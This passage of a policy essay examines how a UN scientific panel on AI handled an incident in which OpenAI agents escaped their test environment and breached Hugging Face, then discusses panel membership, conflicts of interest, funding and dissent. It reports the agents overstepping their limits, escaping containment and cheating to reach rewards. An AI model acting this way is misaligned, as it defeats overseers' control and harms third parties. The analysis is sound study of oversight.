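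Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, but could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $100 million. Even if courts always held it responsible, it would have a financial reason to spend no more than $100 million a year on prevention, a tenth of what prevention could be worth to everyone else.

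Liability therefore works much better for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI could presumably afford to pay for the damage, than for the disaster the panel fears. Whether governments need more than liability depends on how likely that disaster is, and the critics hoped to avoid forecasting that. They were also asking the panel to favour a particular policy, which its mandate forbids.

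Finally, the critics complained of the panel's own "structural opacity." In July, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) had already argued that the panel had not made clear how it secured and demonstrated its independence. Four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

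According to the panel's press release, its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. This addresses concerns about UN interference, but not about members' links to industry or its funders. Disclosing those links would help readers decide how far to trust the panel, but it would not show which reading of the incident was right. A suspicious reader could imagine someone with ties to AI investors wanting to spare OpenAI the blame, or to exaggerate how powerful its models were.

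### A partial defence and some other readings

Bengio had answered part of the framing complaint before anyone made it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted on his website on 11 September, he compared saying that an AI system "seeks" something to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. He wrote that his wording was not meant to absolve developers, because the behaviour resulted from the path they had chosen. He added that corporate responsibility and cybersecurity also mattered but were only part of risk management.

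Bengio offered his explanation as a set of hypotheses. Developers train agents by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the agents act as if they were still pursuing the reward, and more capable agents are better at finding ways to get it, including ways nobody wanted. This is very close to the critics' account of fixed goals and logical shortcuts. The main difference is that Bengio expects the behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless companies change how they train their most advanced models.

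Other experts had split along similar lines as soon as the news broke. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quoted Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, replied in effect that OpenAI had not tried hard enough. Khlaaf said the test environment had never been truly sealed off, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet.

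Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, agreed that the agent had "not gone rogue", as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had cheated to do what it was asked. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to a popular account that described them as civilisations.

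These experts tended to find the kind of failure they study, much as ecologists and molecular biologists did in Sarewitz's example of genetically modified crops. Some tried to combine the explanations. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, pointed out that developers train agents to persist and that OpenAI had left these agents considerable freedom to choose their methods. Singh called this freedom "delegated discretion", a term that covers both the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's role in allowing it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, proposed what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

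The investigation by METR and Redwood changed at least one person's mind. The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist who argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) decided that the investigation had provided that evidence. He had said in advance what would persuade him, which probably made it easier to admit that he had been persuaded. But he also thought there were no good options for dealing with the problem, so recognizing the danger did not lead him to a policy.

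### What more evidence could settle

The two readings are more compatible than they sound. The incident would not have happened if OpenAI had contained its agents properly or if the agents had stayed within their limits, so two people can blame different failures while agreeing on how it happened. OpenAI also trained the agents and built the environment, so someone could accept all three of Bengio's conditions and hold the company responsible for each.

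The remaining points of dispute are of different kinds:

| Point of dispute | Kind | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI have prevented the intrusion by acting on early warnings? | Fact | Yes, and OpenAI's own report indicates that it could |
| Did the agents violate clear instructions, or were the instructions weak? | Fact | Yes, if investigators can see the full instructions and records |
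| Does an agent's written reasoning explain its actions? | Fact | Partly, through experiments that change the reasoning and observe what the agent does |
| Will better containment be enough for more capable agents? | Forecast | Only gradually, as companies test new models |
| Will liability make companies careful enough? | Forecast | Partly, once courts have decided some cases |
| How much should a possible catastrophe count beside harm that has already happened? | Value | No |
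| Is the incident mainly about AI agents or about a company? | Framing | No, though evidence can show what each version leaves out |

The critics' best evidence concerns the first point. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's staff saw models escaping the test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company did not by default monitor models under evaluation. The panel could accept this evidence and still keep its forecast, because a company can be careless with a technology that is also becoming harder to control.

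Researchers could test the forecast about containment by counting attempts to escape separately from successful escapes. Suppose a company tightens its security and then runs 1,000 tests on a new model. Successful escapes fall from five to one, but attempts rise from 10 to 40. The rise in attempts would suggest that the new model was more inclined to break out and that the company was depending more heavily on its security. Anyone who counted only successful escapes would miss this and conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

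Companies hold most of the data for such a comparison and don't have to publish it. Booth says the incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI so had no legal duty to disclose this incident. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) say the limits of the outside investigation were even more frightening than its findings.

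Government inquiries may fill some of the gaps. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident. But they warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions could end up helping the company defend itself. Evidence cannot settle which framing is right, but the framing can determine which evidence investigators collect. An investigator who thinks the agents went rogue will ask for records of what the agents did, while one who suspects negligence will ask who read the warnings in May.

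No inquiry will settle disagreements about values. Two ministers could agree on everything the investigators found and still spend their budgets differently, one on research into controlling future AI agents and the other on lawyers to enforce existing law.

### Would printing both readings have helped?

The panel could have given one agreed account of the incident, then set out both explanations and what each implied. If the main failure was poor oversight, regulators should check that companies monitor their tests and act on warnings, and courts can deal with the damage. If it was the training, those measures may only delay further incidents, and governments would also have reason to fund other training methods or restrict tests of the most capable agents.

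Officials who saw both readings side by side would also notice where they overlap. Incident reports, independent investigators and better monitoring make sense under either one, so a government could adopt them without deciding who was right. This would be especially useful to countries without their own AI researchers, which Salvaggio feared would have only the panel's account to rely on.

Giving two explanations equal space might lead readers to assume that both have equal support on every point. The evidence that OpenAI missed warnings is much firmer than any forecast about future agents, and the panel would have to say so. It would also have to decide which readings to include, and it had little time, since it published the brief only 26 days after METR's investigation came out.

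Still, the rival reading was easy to find. Khlaaf and Woodward had proposed versions of it in July. Salvaggio had complained that the panel left developers out of its explanations even before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. The panel's own brief included some of the same material. It discussed liability and called poor cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it gave much more weight to loss of control.

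A brief that treated the two explanations more equally would have served governments better. The panel can still write one, because it released this version as an unedited advance copy and said it would post updates. Even that might not satisfy Tucker and colleagues, who believe that liability is reason enough to act, because a panel that cannot recommend policies could report their argument but not endorse it.

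## Who should sit on the body, and who should pay for it?

The members of a review body decide which questions to ask and which studies to trust, so choosing them affects a report before anyone starts writing it. For example, a panel with more lawyers and fewer computer scientists might have opened its brief on the OpenAI incident with liability, which Tucker and colleagues thought the UN panel had sidelined.

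People can contribute without being members. Members write the report and are accountable for it, reviewers comment on drafts, witnesses supply evidence and answer questions, and funders pay for the work. Someone with a strong stake in the findings may be an excellent witness even if they would make a poor member.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN ran an open call for panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, about one in 65, and the General Assembly appointed them as a single list. A government that disliked one candidate therefore had to accept that person, abstain or vote against all 40.

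The UN General Assembly had asked for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations. It allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. The 40 members chosen were 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries.

The nationality limit is weaker than it looks because people who work for American institutions don't necessarily count as American. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists only two Americans, but eight members hold posts at universities in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Based on the published biographies, these appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The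 UN counts them as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, so none of them takes one of the two American places.

Nationality still matters. Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and may well know more about AI in East Africa than most professors in California do. But a nationality rule cannot limit the influence of American companies. The affiliation limit does so only partly, because it stops one company from having three members but would allow ten companies to have two each.

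### Technical researchers and social scientists

The body must include technical researchers, because nobody else on a panel can reliably judge whether a test measures what its designers think it measures, or whether a model has memorised the answers.

Researchers also have interests, even when they work for universities. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. Researchers may also overrate the problems they work on. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit trying to develop safer AI, so a warning about current training methods also strengthens the case for his research. He may equally have gone into that research because he already believed the warning.

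In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not question those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, so that readers could tell whether the ranking reflected considered judgement or just who happened to be on the panel.

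Ethicists and social scientists know more than computer scientists about what happens once people use the technology. A computer scientist can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, but a psychologist is better equipped to find out how the flattery affects a lonely teenager. Ethicists and social scientists are also more likely to notice what a definition leaves out. Salvaggio praised the panel for writing that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", then argued that its own definition of AI undermined the point. A reviewer of the draft could raise the same objection, but by then the definition may already have shaped every chapter. Ethicists and social scientists should therefore be members from the first meeting.

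Scholars who study injustice are biased towards finding it, and may present a moral view as a finding. Some also know too little about how AI models work to tell a new problem from an old one. Working with technical researchers should correct some of this, as long as neither group greatly outnumbers the other.

At the launch in July, Ressa described the members as physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, with a philosopher and a journalist, according to the United Nations transcript. But most of the published biographies describe computer scientists and engineers. They mention one philosopher, one former chief economist and one specialist in children's rights. The biographies are short and may omit other training, but the panel still looks short of expertise in the economy, human rights and culture, all of which it has to assess. It can consult outside experts informally,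 but experts who join only briefly have little say in what the panel studies.

### Governments

Officials know which decisions they have to make and when. Governments also hold evidence that professors cannot easily get, such as tax and employment records and classified research on weapons. But a minister who has promised to attract AI companies will not welcome a report on the dangers of AI, and a government that wants to restrict a rival's technology may want those dangers exaggerated. Governments should therefore fund the body, suggest questions and review drafts, but leave the writing to others.

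The Safety Report gives them roughly this role. The UK government published a list of the report's expert advisers that includes France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure. The adviser listed for India was Balaraman Ravindran, a professor who now sits on the UN panel in a personal capacity.

During negotiations over the UN panel, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries' worry was reasonable, because choosing experts by scientific reputation favours countries with famous universities. But if governments choose their own experts, they can also pick people who are loyal to them.

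Ukraine made that complaint when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that Ukraine's representative abstained and expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The only Russian on the panel, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine is at war with Russia and was hardly a neutral judge, but the same complaint could reasonably apply to other members. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

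According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise gives them a good reason to refuse an order, but it helps less when a member knows, without being told, what their employer would like to read and wants to keep their job.

### Companies

AI company employees know about unreleased models, undisclosed failures and how hundreds of millions of people use their products. Companies also employ many of the people who could interpret this information. In 2011, 42% of people with new AI doctorates stayed in academia, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did and over 70% went into industry, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website. A panel that excludes company employees therefore excludes most recently trained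 specialists.

Employees of AI developers have an obvious bias, since a finding that a model is dangerous could cost their employer a lot of money. They may also be unable to speak freely. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the firms represented on the panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

Four employees of the large American firms on a panel of 40 could have more influence than their number suggests, because influence depends on who writes which chapter. Suppose six members draft the chapter on the most capable models, and all four are among them because they know the subject best. They would make up two-thirds of the chapter's authors, though only a tenth of the panel. This would matter even more if working groups could publish preliminary drafts on their own approval, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent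 Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes.

The EU has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports enforcement of its AI Act. Under a European Commission regulation (2025), the panel's experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Otherwise, an employee of one company could end up helping to investigate a competitor. The UN panel has no enforcement power, which partly justifies a looser rule.

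The EU's rule could also exclude people who raise little concern if it were applied to the UN panel. Vukosi Marivate, a South African professor, co-founded Lelapa AI, a start-up that works on African languages. Leslie Teo leads the team behind SEA-LION, an open-source model for Southeast Asia. A narrower ban, covering only employees of the few companies that train the most capable models, would remove the most serious conflicts of interest and keep experts like these.

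The excluded employees could still give evidence. IARC, the cancer agency that assessed glyphosate, invites some scientists with conflicts of interest as "invited specialists", who share what they know but take no part in the evaluation. Companies should also review drafts for factual errors, as they do for the Safety Report, and their comments should be published. Companies can be heard at the UN without seats on a scientific panel. In July, Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were setting up a separate AI commission, with the chief executives of Salesforce and Amazon among its members.

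### Civil society

Charities, unions and campaign groups often hear about a problem before anyone has studied it, because the people affected come to them for help. A children's helpline may learn about a new kind of deepfake months before a researcher can design a survey. But campaigners naturally choose the cases most likely to win support, and they depend on donors with their own views. These groups are usually most useful as reviewers and as witnesses, who can say what is happening but not how common it is.

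Some people from civil society also make good members because they can interpret evidence as well as supply it. Two examples on the UN panel are Ressa, who co-founded the news site Rappler, and Bilal Mateen, a physician by training who is chief AI officer at the health non-profit PATH.

However, few small organisations could afford to lend a member of staff. A UN official told reporters that the panel's members would be unpaid, according to Citizen Portal. In the three months after its first meeting, the panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Microsoft can give an employee time for that, but a charity with five staff would struggle. The General Assembly encouraged donors to pay travel costs for participants from developing countries, which helps with the in-person meeting but not the online ones. Paying members whose employers cannot release them would probably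 increase diversity more than another rule about nationality.

### Who should see members' interests?

A scientific panel can lose its authority if people suspect its motives. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine reports "however competent a panel may be".

UN candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members have to keep doing so. But the General Assembly did not say that anyone should publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained that the July report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared the practice of three other bodies:

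| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU | It publishes each expert's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Experts declare their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews them |

One recommendation is that the UN panel follow the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in publishing its members' declarations of interests. A good argument for this is that the panel, like the EMA's experts, sometimes assesses particular companies' products. In July, the panel named Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat in its discussion of open-source AI. Meta, Google and Sberbank each employ a member of the panel, and another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Anyone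 writing about open-source AI would mention Llama and Qwen, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but a published declaration beside the text would let readers judge for themselves.

Publishing declarations of interest may deter some good candidates, who may not want strangers to examine their investments or, in some countries, may have reason to fear the attention. Confidential declarations avoid this, but the public then has to trust the committee that reads them. A compromise would be to publish employers, grants and shareholdings in AI companies, and let a committee review family matters privately.

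Disclosure also does not remove a conflict of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues therefore wanted a standing committee that could keep teams of authors balanced and make members withdraw from particular decisions. Setting one up would be harder at the UN than at the IPCC, where member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest. The General Assembly left the UN panel to write its own procedures, so its members will decide how strictly to police their own conflicts. When the members were appointed, Britain urged them to publish the procedures they agreed on.

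In September 2026, Ahmed reported in the British newspaper Byline Times on donor ties that involved funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement does not show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. How serious such a tie is depends on its details. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic gains when the company does well, while a foundation that once gave OpenAI a charitable grant may gain nothing. The member's own link could be a salary, a research grant or a seat on the same committee. If members' declarations had been public, readers could have checked the newspaper's findings against them.

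The panel's critics also have connections to it. Virginia Dignum sat on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the panel, and the website that carried the July critique has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the panel's donors. Both facts appear below the article, so readers can take them into account without anyone having had to withdraw.

### Donors and the secretariat

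The panel thanked four donors in its July report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation created by eBay's founder and his wife. It did not say how much each gave, how much of that was help in kind, or whether there were conditions. The amounts matter because a panel can survive losing a donor who pays 5% of its costs far more easily than one who pays 80%. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues also found it awkward that a panel which warns about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fund whose money comes from technology wealth.

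The panel needs donors because the General Assembly told the UN to support it "within existing resources", which meant no new budget. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues suggested pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular report. Pooling makes it harder for a donor to use money to decide what the panel studies, but it does not help much if one donor supplies most of the pool and could withdraw. Some donors may also give less when they cannot choose what they pay for.

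A share of the regular UN budget would be fairer, since every country contributes to it under an agreed formula. It would not be entirely secure, though. At the launch of the panel's report, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay in full and on time.

Companies could also fund the panel through compulsory fees. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees that drug companies must pay. Compulsory fees protect independence better than donations because companies can't threaten to withhold them. Governments could charge AI developers a fee based on the computing power they use and pass the money to the panel. This would require legislation, and many people would still distrust a panel funded by the industry.

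The people who organise the panel's work can also influence it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN agencies compete for money and responsibilities in AI, and governments wanted to draw on several of them and limit the agencies to administrative work. The Office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies.

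The UN says that the panel's findings do not need its approval. The panel also had the three people who helped with editing and drafting report to it, not to the UN, on the content of the text. These protections are useful, but the secretariat also included nine rapporteurs from UN agencies, and the panel did not describe a similar arrangement for them.

Staff who take notes, find studies and suggest wording can influence a report even if they have no role in approving it. The panel called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and several UN agencies would presumably like to host one. Nothing suggests that the agencies' staff wrote that sentence, but readers cannot check. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues want a clear separation between the scientific work and the secretariat. A simpler first step would be to have everyone who works on the text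 answer to the panel, and to publish what each person did.

### How much can outsiders see?

A panel with ideal members and funding would still depend on companies for much of its evidence. In 2023, industry produced 51 notable AI models and academia produced 15, according to an article on the OECD's website. The article also cites a review that found major developers published almost nothing about their models' effects.

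Suppose a developer tries ten ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and three work. If it publishes only the seven that failed, even the most careful reviewers of the published evidence will conclude that the safeguards always hold. Adding more reviewers, or more honest ones, would not correct the mistake.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues accused the UN panel of relying heavily on evidence from AI developers and organisations close to them, even though the panel itself had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, gives an example. The panel's account of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, cites two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model.

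The post calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents. That is a little unfair to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and is well placed to know whether the flaws a model finds in it are real. But all three sources had some reason to present the programme as a success, and the panel could have said so.

Outsiders can see different amounts depending on their relationship with the company:

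- **Anyone** can read what a company publishes and test the models it has released.
- **Invited testers** can try a model before release. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other subjects.
- **Reviewers with confidential access** can check a company's own safety claims. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of an internal review. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

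The most ambitious comparison so far was a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that began in February 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The aim, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was to assess the danger from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Outsiders could not have studied this from published material. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

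The companies can presumably refuse even this access next time, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if it is free to publish.

A review body gains from all this only when the evaluators publish. It could ask to see the confidential evidence itself, but the broad membership that makes the UN panel legitimate also makes it harder for companies to trust the panel with secrets. OpenAI, for example, would be reluctant to show unreleased models to a panel that includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, and the US government might object to showing them to members from China and Russia.

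The article on the OECD's website suggests that government AI safety institutes could act as go-betweens. They could examine confidential material and give the panel a summary to publish. This would protect the companies' secrets, but readers and most panel members would have to trust the institutes, most of which belong to rich countries. The panel could at least tell readers what kind of evidence each important claim rests on. METR already tries to mark conclusions that depend on non-public information, and the panel could also mark claims that rest on a developer's own tests.

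### What each choice gives up

The UN panel could improve its independence considerably without waiting for governments to agree on anything. It could publish members' ties to AI companies and keep people from writing about their employers' products. It could also ask its donors to let it publish what they gave. More social scientists, steadier funding and better access to evidence would take longer, because they depend on governments and companies. The main options all have a price:

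| Design choice | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bar everyone with ties to an AI provider | Clear independence from industry | Much recent expertise, including founders of small firms in poorer countries |
| Bar only employees of frontier developers | Removes the most serious conflicts | First-hand knowledge of unreleased models, unless companies send witnesses |
| Admit them, but not to chapters on their employers' products | Keeps their expertise on other subjects | Simplicity, because someone has to decide which subjects affect an employer |
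| Publish members' interests | Readers can judge for themselves | Members' privacy, and perhaps some good candidates |
| Have a committee review interests in confidence | Members may be more candid | The public's ability to check |
| Let governments nominate members | Countries feel that the report is partly theirs | Some independence from governments |
| Pay members who need it | Small organisations and poorer countries can take part | Money for other work |
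| Pool voluntary donations | Donors cannot easily buy a topic | Donations from those who want to choose one |
| Charge developers a compulsory fee | Steady money that companies cannot withhold | Speed, because it needs new laws, and the appearance of independence |
| Move the secretariat outside the UN's policy offices | Less influence from agencies with plans of their own | Their staff and contacts with governments |
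| Use only published evidence | Anyone can check the findings | Most of what companies know |
| Let a small, vetted group see confidential evidence | Better-informed findings | Equality among members, and readers' ability to check |

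## How should it handle dissent, government approval and speed?

Suppose 28 of a panel's 40 experts accept the sentence "AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people". Eight think the evidence is too weak, and four think something else explains the employment figures. The 28 could outvote the others or soften the sentence until everyone accepts it. They could also grade the evidence for it or print the rival explanations beside it. They would then have to decide whether governments may change the wording, and how long to spend checking it before the figures go out of date.

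The UN panel has to write its own rules on matters such as dissent, government approval and speed. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments could not agree on a full set of principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the details to the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

### How the IPCC grades its findings

IPCC authors use a common vocabulary to describe how sure they are. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how it works.

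The authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same finding. The authors then judge whether agreement is low, medium or high. They use both judgements to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should raise their confidence, but they have no fixed formula.

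If the authors can also estimate a probability, they can use a word from a second scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, and probability describes how likely an event is. Experts could therefore have high confidence that a terrorist attack using AI is unlikely this year. The probability ranges for these terms overlap, so something with a 95% chance of happening is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give the exact range when they can. They also warn against writing "about as likely as not" when the authors don't know.

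The Singapore Consensus says that a biological attack "may be possible". This vocabulary would have made that statement clearer by requiring either a likelihood range or an admission that its writers could not give one.

The guidance also protects dissent among authors. Groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and they can stay too close to figures from earlier reports. One remedy is for each author to write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors should say so instead of assigning a confidence level that nobody can justify. Many of the most contested claims about AI would probably fall into this category, which ministers may find frustrating.

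One weakness of the system is that "medium confidence" can mean that the experts all agree about a handful of studies or that they are divided over a large body of research. In the first case a government might pay for more studies, while in the second it should ask why the experts disagree. The full chapter has to explain the judgement, but a busy official may read only the summary.

The system may also make reports too cautious. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) measured how often IPCC authors expressed certainty and uncertainty, and concluded that the assessments were conservative. Bommasani acknowledges the related criticism that IPCC authors who want consensus concentrate on outcomes they can agree to quantify, and may play down more extreme ones. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because experts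 disagree most about the extreme risks.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to prevent this by encouraging authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects. An AI panel could do so by publishing the whole range of its members' estimates. If most members put a risk below 1% and five put it above 20%, a government would want to know about the five, even if it decided they were wrong.

### Votes, dissenting statements and rival views

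Voting is a quicker way to deal with disagreement. According to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the AI Act must have voting rules, including rules for the "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The panel must also publish its rules.

Voting works well for practical decisions, such as which subject to study next, but poorly for scientific questions, because the result depends on who happens to be a member. If most members are computer scientists, a vote on how AI will affect jobs will mainly reflect their views on economics. A vote can also hide disagreement. In the dioxin study, anyone who read only the pathologists' conclusion would not have known how close their vote was.

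According to Bommasani, IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to agree on findings by argument rather than by vote. If they fail, they can describe the alternative interpretations in the report.

The UN panel also aimed for consensus, but gave its members a way to dissent. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the panel had met in Madrid in April and discussed what would happen if one member's strong objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. The members decided that each of them would review the finished text and could then approve it or disagree. No single member could veto the majority's view, but the report would state any disagreement at the end, an option nobody used.

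Ressa told the same meeting that "consensus has a cost". She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the panel for presenting "a smoothed broad consensus" when it had a mandate to document disagreements. They saw disagreement among 40 experts as normal and useful. They asked the panel to explain how many members must agree before it claims a consensus and how it treats minority views. They also wanted it to grade its confidence, as the IPCC does, and to publish summaries of its meetings.

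The complaint is largely justified. Panel members could dissent only at the end of the process, and only from the report as a whole. A member who disliked three sentences had to either let them pass or add a public objection to the end of a report they had spent months writing. Unsurprisingly, nobody objected. The panel's disclaimer that members need not endorse every point suggests that some had reservations, but readers cannot tell which findings these concerned, or whether "broad consensus" means 25 members or 39. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used nearly the same disclaimer in 2024, but called its agreement a "majority consensus", which at least implies there was a minority.

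However, publishing full records of the panel's meetings could make the problem worse, because a member whose government or employer dislikes a finding may speak more freely in private. The panel could instead publish an anonymous count for its most important findings, with the reasons on each side. An entry could be as short as "Thirty-one members accept this finding, and nine think the evidence is too weak."

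A review body could also present rival views side by side. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the panel include "all credible positions" on an issue. They thought this would make a single report easier to write and tell readers more about the uncertainty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their proposal while governments were still negotiating the panel's design.

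The experts would still have to agree on which answers were credible, even though they would no longer have to agree on a single answer. If they set the standard too low, a fringe theory could get as much space as a well-supported one, and if they set it too high, they would hide real dissent. They could ask the supporters of each view to cite published evidence and say what would change their minds. This would not settle every case, but it would exclude people who only want to keep a question open.

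### What approval by governments buys

Governments edit the summary of each main IPCC report line by line. According to Bommasani, the scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus. Once governments endorse the summary, they are not supposed to renegotiate its findings in the UN climate talks, which gives the text a "perceived binding force", in the words of other researchers Bommasani quotes.

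The best argument for government approval is that officials who have spent days on a text know what it means and have accepted it in public. A government that dislikes a finding also has to argue against it in front of the scientists who wrote it, and may find it has no good argument. The approved text can still be strong, as when governments accepted in 2021 that human influence on the climate was "unequivocal".

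Tucker and colleagues nevertheless call this procedure the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations says approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

The scientists' veto also works better against false statements than against vague ones. Suppose they write that AI agents broke their developers' rules in 30% of tests, and the government of a country with large AI companies proposes replacing this with "AI agents sometimes behave in unintended ways". The scientists would find it hard to veto the new wording as unscientific, because it is true, but a legislator would learn much less from it.

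Approval does not guarantee lasting acceptance either. The United States helped approve IPCC summaries for decades, but President Trump still ordered the country to leave the panel.

Governments have no power to approve or amend what the UN panel writes. At the June briefing, less than two weeks before the preliminary report came out, they could only say what they hoped to find in it:

- The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations.
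- India wanted the panel to give equal attention to the opportunities of AI.
- France urged the experts not to be afraid to sound the alarm.
- Russia expected the text to be politically neutral.

Under line-by-line approval, each of these wishes could have led to a long negotiation. Bengio simply answered that the panel did not make recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

The disadvantage is that no government has accepted any sentence in the report, so a delegate at the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss the panel's findings, can dispute a fact without contradicting anything their country has agreed to. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings policymakers consider irrelevant.

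### The Oxford compromise

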